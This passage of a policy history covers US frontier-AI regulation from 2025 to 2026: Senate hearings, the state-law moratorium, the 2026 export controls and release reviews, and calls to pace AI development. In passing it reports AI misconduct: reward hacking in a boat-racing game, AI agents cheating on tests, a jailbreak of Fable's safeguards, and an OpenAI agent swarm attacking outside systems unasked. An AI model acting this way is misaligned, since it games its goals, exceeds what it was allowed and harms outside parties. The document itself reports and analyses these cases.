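Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race with China if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He said that AI depends on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, people would use better products from somewhere else.

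The question was leading. Cruz had just described SB 1047 as a bill that would have made models register with something like a motor vehicle department, and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". But the legislature had passed it by large majorities, and it did not require official approval. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then said he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. Altman was therefore rejecting something no senator in the room had proposed, though he could still have distinguished it from licensing a handful of the most capable models and did not do so.

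His other answers were milder. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said it was not and added that "some policy is good". He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a risk-based approach made sense to him. The table compares his positions at the two hearings.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | A new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence | Prior approval would be "disastrous" |
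| Safety standards | The agency should write them, including tests a model must pass before release | Industry should work them out first; a government body could adopt them later |
| Outside checks | The law should require independent audits | External testing is a "critical part" of OpenAI's own process |
| Level of government | A federal agency, with international rules to follow | One "light touch" federal framework; 50 sets of state rules would be "quite bad" |
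| Cost of regulation | Strict rules could let China catch up and burden small companies | Strict rules could cost American companies their lead and their users |

The largest changes concern who sets the standards for AI. By 2025 Altman wanted companies to settle them before government adopted them. Asked at a hearing whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards, he said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The three other witnesses, including Microsoft's Brad Smith, said yes.

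Altman said little about danger. In his written statement he mentioned "new risk areas" and argued that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, but most of the statement was about progress and infrastructure. Late in the hearing John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity. Altman said he felt small next to the technology and that people had to approach it with "humility and some caution", but he didn't ask for any rule requiring that caution.

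### Why he changed his position

Altman's own explanation, which he gave to Schatz, was that he had become "more afraid" that policy could go too far as he learned more about how the world works. His example was Europe, where he said a long process delayed new models. OpenAI staff had a running joke about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU". But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until that August, so other laws, or the company's own caution about the coming rules, must have caused the delays. The example shows that regulation can have drawbacks for users, but not that a licence limited to the most dangerous models would do more harm than good.

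Evidence about AI itself should have pushed him the other way. In 2023 he had told Mazie Hirono that licences were for the systems that would come as the industry approached AGI. In his 2025 statement he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, so by his own forecast the models he had wanted to license were close.

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that Altman had spoken in the same building two years earlier, when the other party was in power. In 2023 senators had asked him how to restrain AI. In 2025 the hearing was about beating China, and Goldman (2025) described "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers" in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, compared the two hearings in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the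 Senate AI Hearing*. The main guess there is that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". Smith's answers support this, since he had favoured licensing in 2023 but in 2025 agreed with Altman and warned that preapproval would slow innovation. It would be a coincidence if both men had independently come to the same new view of regulation just as the government changed, though their companies were also close partners with many of the same interests.

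OpenAI had much more to lose by then. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and in January Altman had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. The company needed permits, electricity and chips, and wanted legal certainty about the data it could train on. Altman admitted he was "talking my book a little bit" when he argued that the United States had to win with its products.

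The change of administration cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was still president. The company began to resist binding rules when a legislature was about to impose them. That points to the company's own interests as the main reason for the change. The new administration made it easy, and perhaps rewarding, to reject licensing so bluntly. A sincere loss of faith in regulators could also have contributed, but nobody outside the company can measure how much.

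### The ten-year moratorium

Within days of the hearing, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except for laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. It would not have put any federal safety rules in their place. The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May.

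Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass by a simple majority but exclude provisions with no real effect on the budget. Cruz therefore tied the ten-year moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding in the text his committee released on 5 June, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Formally, the only penalty for states that regulated AI would have been losing access to this fund, which would support AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

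The labs disagreed about the moratorium. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year freeze made no sense without a federal plan. He wanted a national law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and accepted that it could eventually supersede state laws. Altman had told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, in May that 50 sets of rules would slow OpenAI down, which he said was in nobody's interest. In June he said he favoured some adaptive regulation of the greatest dangers but thought a patchwork of state laws would be a mess. Google had asked for federal preemption of state laws in March. Elon Musk was campaigning against the whole budget bill, chiefly because of its cost.

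The moratorium failed because Republicans split. Axios (2025) reported that some thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. According to IAPP, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids" because she thought it would shield technology companies from lawsuits as well as state regulation.

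Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, during a voting session that lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

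The 99-1 margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz, who had written the Senate version, voted with the majority after the compromise collapsed. The senators were also not voting for rules on frontier AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. Those laws address harms that people already recognise, so legislators did not need warnings from lab leaders to see them.

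The warnings may have helped a little to defeat the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium, turned against it because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. She did not get this argument from Amodei's article, which appeared two days later, but the labs' forecasts had already made it familiar. The vote mattered more for frontier safety than the debate suggested, because it left California free to enact SB 53 that September.

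### Sacks and Clark

On 13 October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and leads its policy work. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark room. The child turns on the light and finds only furniture, but Clark thought people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

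Clark recalled an AI that OpenAI researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle and hit the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He feared that much more capable systems might also pursue goals their makers had not intended, and he saw early signs of AI helping to build its successors. He urged the labs to listen to the public's fears, and he urged the public to press the labs to disclose more.

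David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's AI adviser, responded on X the next day: "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Vance had made the same argument in Paris without naming a company.

Some facts supported Sacks. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, and it wanted government to act on the dangers it described. A well-funded lab can also afford to comply more easily than a small one. But OpenAI had counted 781 state bills by March, and many covered issues, such as deepfakes, that had little to do with Anthropic's warnings. SB 53 also has a revenue threshold that exempts the start-ups Sacks was defending from the law's main duties.

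Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. On 21 October Amodei published a longer reply. He stressed Anthropic's agreement with the administration, citing its contract with the Defense Department, its praise for much of Trump's AI Action Plan and a recent remark by Vance about maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms. He wrote that the company preferred a federal standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted, and noted that it exempted smaller developers. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

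The point about customers answers only part of the charge. Anthropic has good reason to want many start-ups building products on its models, but not start-ups training competing models. The revenue threshold is better evidence against the charge because it protects those competitors too, at least until they grow. Sacks could still have argued that lighter state laws lead to heavier ones. But he offered no evidence that Anthropic disbelieved its own warnings, and a company can believe in a danger and also benefit from rules against it.

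Amodei did not withdraw the warnings, but he emphasized patriotism and common ground first. In 2023, senators of both parties had thanked executives for being candid about risk, but by October 2025 a lab chief who spoke of danger had to reassure the White House that he was not its opponent.

### The December order against state laws

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting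 state standards. This could affect transparency laws such as SB 53. Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws but leave states some room on matters such as child safety.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states too heavily. A conflict with federal law was hard to argue for frontier safety, because Congress had passed no safety statute for a state law to conflict with. OpenAI had recognised this problem in its March footnote.

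A draft that leaked in November criticised SB 53 as a burdensome law based on mere speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order left that out and criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The draft is the clearest sign that some officials objected to the warnings themselves as well as to the cost of complying with state laws.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and in March the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. In late 2026 the order still had not removed the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI plainly did not expect the order to eliminate California's SB 53 when it asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026. The order may have been more effective as a threat. Hochul signed New York's weakened law days after Trump issued the order, although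 the industry had been pressing her for changes since June.

### Whether the warnings backfired

Altman's warnings hardly had a chance to influence Washington in 2025, because he seldom made them there. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, and he told senators that requiring government approval would be disastrous. Anthropic is a better test of whether such warnings change policy, because Amodei and Clark kept making them. The administration responded with suspicion and tried to block the kind of law they supported.

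The warnings did not create that opposition. The Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and its leaders had other reasons for wanting fewer rules, including competition with China, concern about censorship and a general dislike of regulation. But executives' requests for safety rules let Vance and Sacks present deregulation as a defence of small companies against large ones, which is more appealing than defending the whole industry. The warnings helped opponents of safety rules in that way, though the administration would probably have taken much the same course without them.

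The warnings also had some effect. The administration kept a federal body that tests frontier models and, in its July action plan, directed it to examine them for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials accepted warnings about foreign adversaries and weapons more readily than warnings about AI escaping human control. But participation in the testing remained voluntary, so a lab could still decide what to show the government and when.

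## Government control over model releases in mid-2026

At the start of 2026, a lab could release any model in the United States, whatever federal testers thought of it. By the end of June, without any new law from Congress, the Trump administration had made one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third.

### Mythos and the June order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Anthropic gave a small group of companies and research partners access through Project Glasswing. According to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, they reported finding and fixing many security problems over the following weeks. Mythos was more persuasive than another essay about danger would have been, because people outside Anthropic could see what the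 model did.

By early May the administration was considering a "review system" that would give it first access to models with strong hacking abilities. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require this, but could run a voluntary scheme through the Commerce Department's testing centre and the federal cybersecurity agency.

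Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed on 2 June. The government's window for examining a model had shrunk from 90 days to 30, but opponents of testing otherwise seem to have won little. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

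The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get a model before the public. They could also work with officials to choose those partners. Under another clause, none of this could be read as authorising mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

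The benchmark covers hacking only. The order does not mention loss of control, the danger that Altman and Amodei had stressed for years.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' citizenship.

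Amazon prompted this. It is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also develops competing ones. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak that got round Fable's safeguards, and that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Bessent already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

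Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

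The Commerce Department relied on an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in detail. Export rules let the department confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The same rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Officials combined these provisions, so letting a foreigner in Ohio use Fable required a licence, just as sending the model abroad would.

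The letter's legal basis was doubtful. One of the provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and Fable's users never see its weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

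The government could have answered that foreign labs copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic had often warned about this. Its warnings about Chinese competitors could therefore have helped to justify the controls against Anthropic. A customer sued to challenge the order on 23 June.

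In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a broader aim than fixing one jailbreak.

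### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it instead announced "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners." Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had raised concerns, and the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

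No legal order compelled OpenAI to comply. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026), but that complying was the best way to reach a wider release. Altman publicly called the delay "bad news".

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process", as quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Fourteen months earlier he had told the Senate that prior government approval would be disastrous. He may have found the actual process less harmful than he feared, but he also had good reason to be polite because OpenAI had more models to release.

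Officials then began to decide who got early access to models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A CNBC report from July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases.

The voluntary framework Trump ordered was due on 1 August. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

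### What the government has not disclosed

Large companies got a preview of the rules and open-source developers largely did not, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish them. The administration's own secrecy gave large companies the kind of advantage that JD Vance had warned about in Paris.

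The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed very little. The government agreed that month to a process for producing the documents, but in early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

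Classifying part of a hacking benchmark is reasonable, because a published test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press accepts this but argues that officials could still state which kinds of ability trigger a review, how much evidence they need, and how the NSA's director decides. It is also unclear whether a company in the scheme may share its models with other governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. This matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

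In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, so the public has also lost an older source of information (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### Whether this is licensing

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, meaning that companies need permission in practice although no law requires it. He set out his reasoning in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created the system, he argued, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. A company may refuse to take part, but every company had seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight,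 and OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks later.

The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, described the June order as an involuntary approval regime in practice. The White House says companies take part freely, and the order's text supports this.

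For the 18 days of the export controls, "licensing" was accurate, because the letter imposed a licence requirement. With GPT-5.6 the government only made a request, and the pressure to comply depended on what officials might do if OpenAI refused. Nobody has shown what would happen to a company that refused. Since August, the framework's secrecy has made the label harder to check and harder for the White House to rebut.

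In 2023, Altman had asked for an agency with a known threshold and independent audits. In 2026, companies instead had to satisfy several offices with different concerns, under standards that outsiders could not read. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

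### What the labs proposed

While officials improvised, the heads of three labs published their own plans. The first was Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in early June. He repeated Anthropic's earlier argument that detailed safety rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, but he thought Mythos had changed this by proving that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

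He therefore wanted to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. His proposal went well beyond SB 53. It also went further than the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic had hesitated to support, which did not require anyone's approval before release.

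OpenAI's federal blueprint, also from June, named loss of control among the risks that a national framework should address, along with weapons, cyberattacks and progress towards AI that improves itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the blueprint's three proposals. Congress would put the main state safety laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law and then override state laws. Congress would also strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre so that it could evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. The government would prepare for attacks across computing, biology and cybersecurity. In 2025 OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In 2026 it still wanted federal law to override state laws, but offered to accept binding duties in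 exchange.

Altman also wanted a US-led forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those who refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he published a preview of his ideas in April and returned to them in the *Financial Times*. Its comparison of the three plans includes Demis Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the body and the federal government would supervise it. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition for selling a model in the United States.

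Hassabis's plan was the easiest for the industry to accept, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. It could start quickly, without waiting for Congress to set up an agency, and it could afford to hire people who understand the models. The government was short of such people. The Commerce Department's testing centre had a budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. The drawback of Hassabis's plan is that the companies under review would fund the reviewer. Amodei's plan also allowed for private testers, but from the first day it gave the government the power to block a release.

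### The "DMV for AI"

Sacks had objected to the administration's own interventions in June, writing that it departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". In August the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X, saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading labs and favour smaller competitors, with exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities. He thought regulation could entrench large companies or restrain them, depending on its requirements.

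Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments known for long queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers faced no such constraint. In his view, Amodei believed that frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side believed it was "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. He conceded that large chains probably find compliance easier than family businesses do, but argued that the public is better off with food safety rules.

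That is a good reply to the claim that safety rules destroy competition, but a weaker one to the worry about queues. A restaurant can open after an inspection and serve much the same food for years, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months. Amodei's own essay partly supports Sacks here. He complained that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators, and feared that AI would overload the system with new candidates. An AI regulator with too few experts could have the same problem.

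Some evidence also supported Sacks's point about China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese models had caught up with the best American ones at hacking. If so, delaying an American model would keep a dangerous ability from fewer people than officials hoped, though a delay would still matter for abilities that only American labs had.

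Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested that assessors examine each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. She told Axios that companies are so eager to launch that any check before release is likely to be rushed, and that a model can do harm inside the company before anyone releases it. Launches would not have to wait for the regular assessments, which would also cover the internal models that a release licence misses.

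### What moved officials

Mythos explains the June order better than any speech does. Altman and Amodei had described catastrophic dangers for years, and in 2025 the administration responded by attacking state safety laws. It began to consider reviewing models within weeks of learning what Mythos could do. The order's exclusive focus on hacking supports this explanation, and the Brennan Center (2026) also traces the order partly to the model's abilities. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face happened in July, too late to have contributed to the order or the export controls.

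Officials did learn about Mythos from Anthropic, however. The company announced the danger, restricted its own product and gave outsiders a chance to confirm the claim. It influenced policy with information far more specific than a warning that AI might go badly. Anthropic persuaded the government to test for the danger it had demonstrated, but not for the ones it had only described.

Amazon's complaint was the immediate cause of the export controls. Whether the jailbreak justified them is disputed, since the government published no evidence of its own. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions a suspicion that officials were not especially frightened and used the jailbreak to hurt a company they disliked. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the limits the company wanted on military uses of its models, and had tried to label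 it a "supply chain risk".

The restriction on GPT-5.6 suggests that the feud between Anthropic and the administration isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, and officials slowed its model too. But OpenAI got a request and could still serve selected customers, while Anthropic got an order and 90 minutes to comply. The feud may therefore better explain how severe the government's action was than why it acted at all. A lack of agreed standards probably made things worse. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is might have prevented the controls. Until Trump revoked it, Biden's order had required companies to report whether testers could trick their models past the safeguards.

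The controls applied to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, had just called for government to have the power to block or reverse releases. Anthropic complied, and repeated that government should have that power under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That position is consistent with Amodei's essay, which called for outside testing and protection against arbitrary decisions. The order of 12 June offered neither. Anthropic's response is still weak evidence that it would accept an unfavourable decision, because Fable might well have passed the test Anthropic proposed. The company and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before the launch.

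Anthropic publicised a dangerous ability in April, and by June the government had pulled its products from the market over the same kind of ability. Other labs might tell officials less to avoid the same outcome.

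## The call to slow AI development, June to September 2026

In June 2026, while Amodei was proposing that the government be able to block dangerous releases, two of his colleagues at Anthropic suggested that AI research might have to slow down. By mid-September, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all publicly agreed. Earlier requests for licences or safety standards mostly concerned products the labs had not yet built, but a slowdown would affect work they were already doing.

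### The option to pause

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a long blog post by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They thought the industry might be approaching "full recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems can design their own successors (Quartz, 2026). Part of their evidence was that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase (Nolan, 2026). People may still have been choosing what to build and checking the results, so this figure doesn't show that research was going five times as fast.

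Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. They hoped this would let alignment research and society's institutions catch up. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nicholas Felstead, a legal scholar writing for Lawfare, noted that it was unusual for a market leader to say it would halt its most lucrative work if its competitors did too.

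Anthropic gave up little by making the offer, because the condition let it carry on as before until everyone else agreed to stop. But the condition also meant that rivals would not be stopping alone, which is the main thing a company in a race needs to know.

Scientific American noted that frontier AI's dependence on enormous computing infrastructure would complicate any attempt to monitor or enforce a slowdown. In 2023, Altman and his co-authors had treated that dependence as an advantage because inspectors could track computing power. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether its chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

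The Internet Governance Project (2026) focused on the record of past warnings more than on enforcement. It compared the post to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and noted that three years later humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3 per cent. That record is a fair reason to discount confident predictions of imminent disaster, but it is little evidence about whether AI was close to automating AI research, which was Clark and Favaro's concern.

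### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of all signatories were anonymous.

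The signatories were a small minority of the companies' staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google and DeepMind's. But they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

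The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need more time, but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

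They were therefore asking for a way to slow AI development, but not for anyone to use it yet. This would require ways to measure how quickly a lab is progressing and to check that it has slowed down when it says it has. Governments would also have to agree on when to require a slowdown and who decides. Such arrangements take time to negotiate, so waiting until a slowdown is urgent could make it impossible.

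This distinction allowed people with different views to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the statement was too soft. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was 2 to 20 per cent or 90 per cent. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either that summer's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was necessary to get so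 many senior people to sign. The 2023 statement on extinction had made a similar compromise and asked governments for nothing, whereas the new one at least made a request that Washington could accept or refuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The day after publication, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition was therefore close to company policy at two of the labs, rather than simply a revolt of worried employees against their bosses.

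On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, supported the letter and also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer, 2026). He cited the warnings of the people building AI, but said the recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were what made the need for rules clear. A month later, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate on the pace of AI development, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They too began with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, which they called a "warning shot".

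### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei thought substantially slowing AI development was untenable. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One concern was the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He thought this recursive self-improvement, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

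The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss, since no one was hurt and the economic damage was small. But he thought a much more capable swarm that behaved no worse could be catastrophic. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

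The argument depends on both reasons. If models were improving slowly, developers could study the breach and correct the problem before the next generation arrived. If models were improving quickly but reliably did what people intended, the danger of losing control would be smaller.

It is harder to say which reason did more to produce the call for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the summer's rogue AI incidents had prompted the July letter. But before the breach, Clark and Favaro had already proposed an option to pause, and the signatories wrote about automated research without mentioning any incident. The breach probably made people more willing to sign a letter whose argument already existed. It better explains why Amodei went from wanting an option in July to wanting a slowdown in September. He may also have seen internal evidence of faster progress over those weeks, but outsiders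 had little way to check it.

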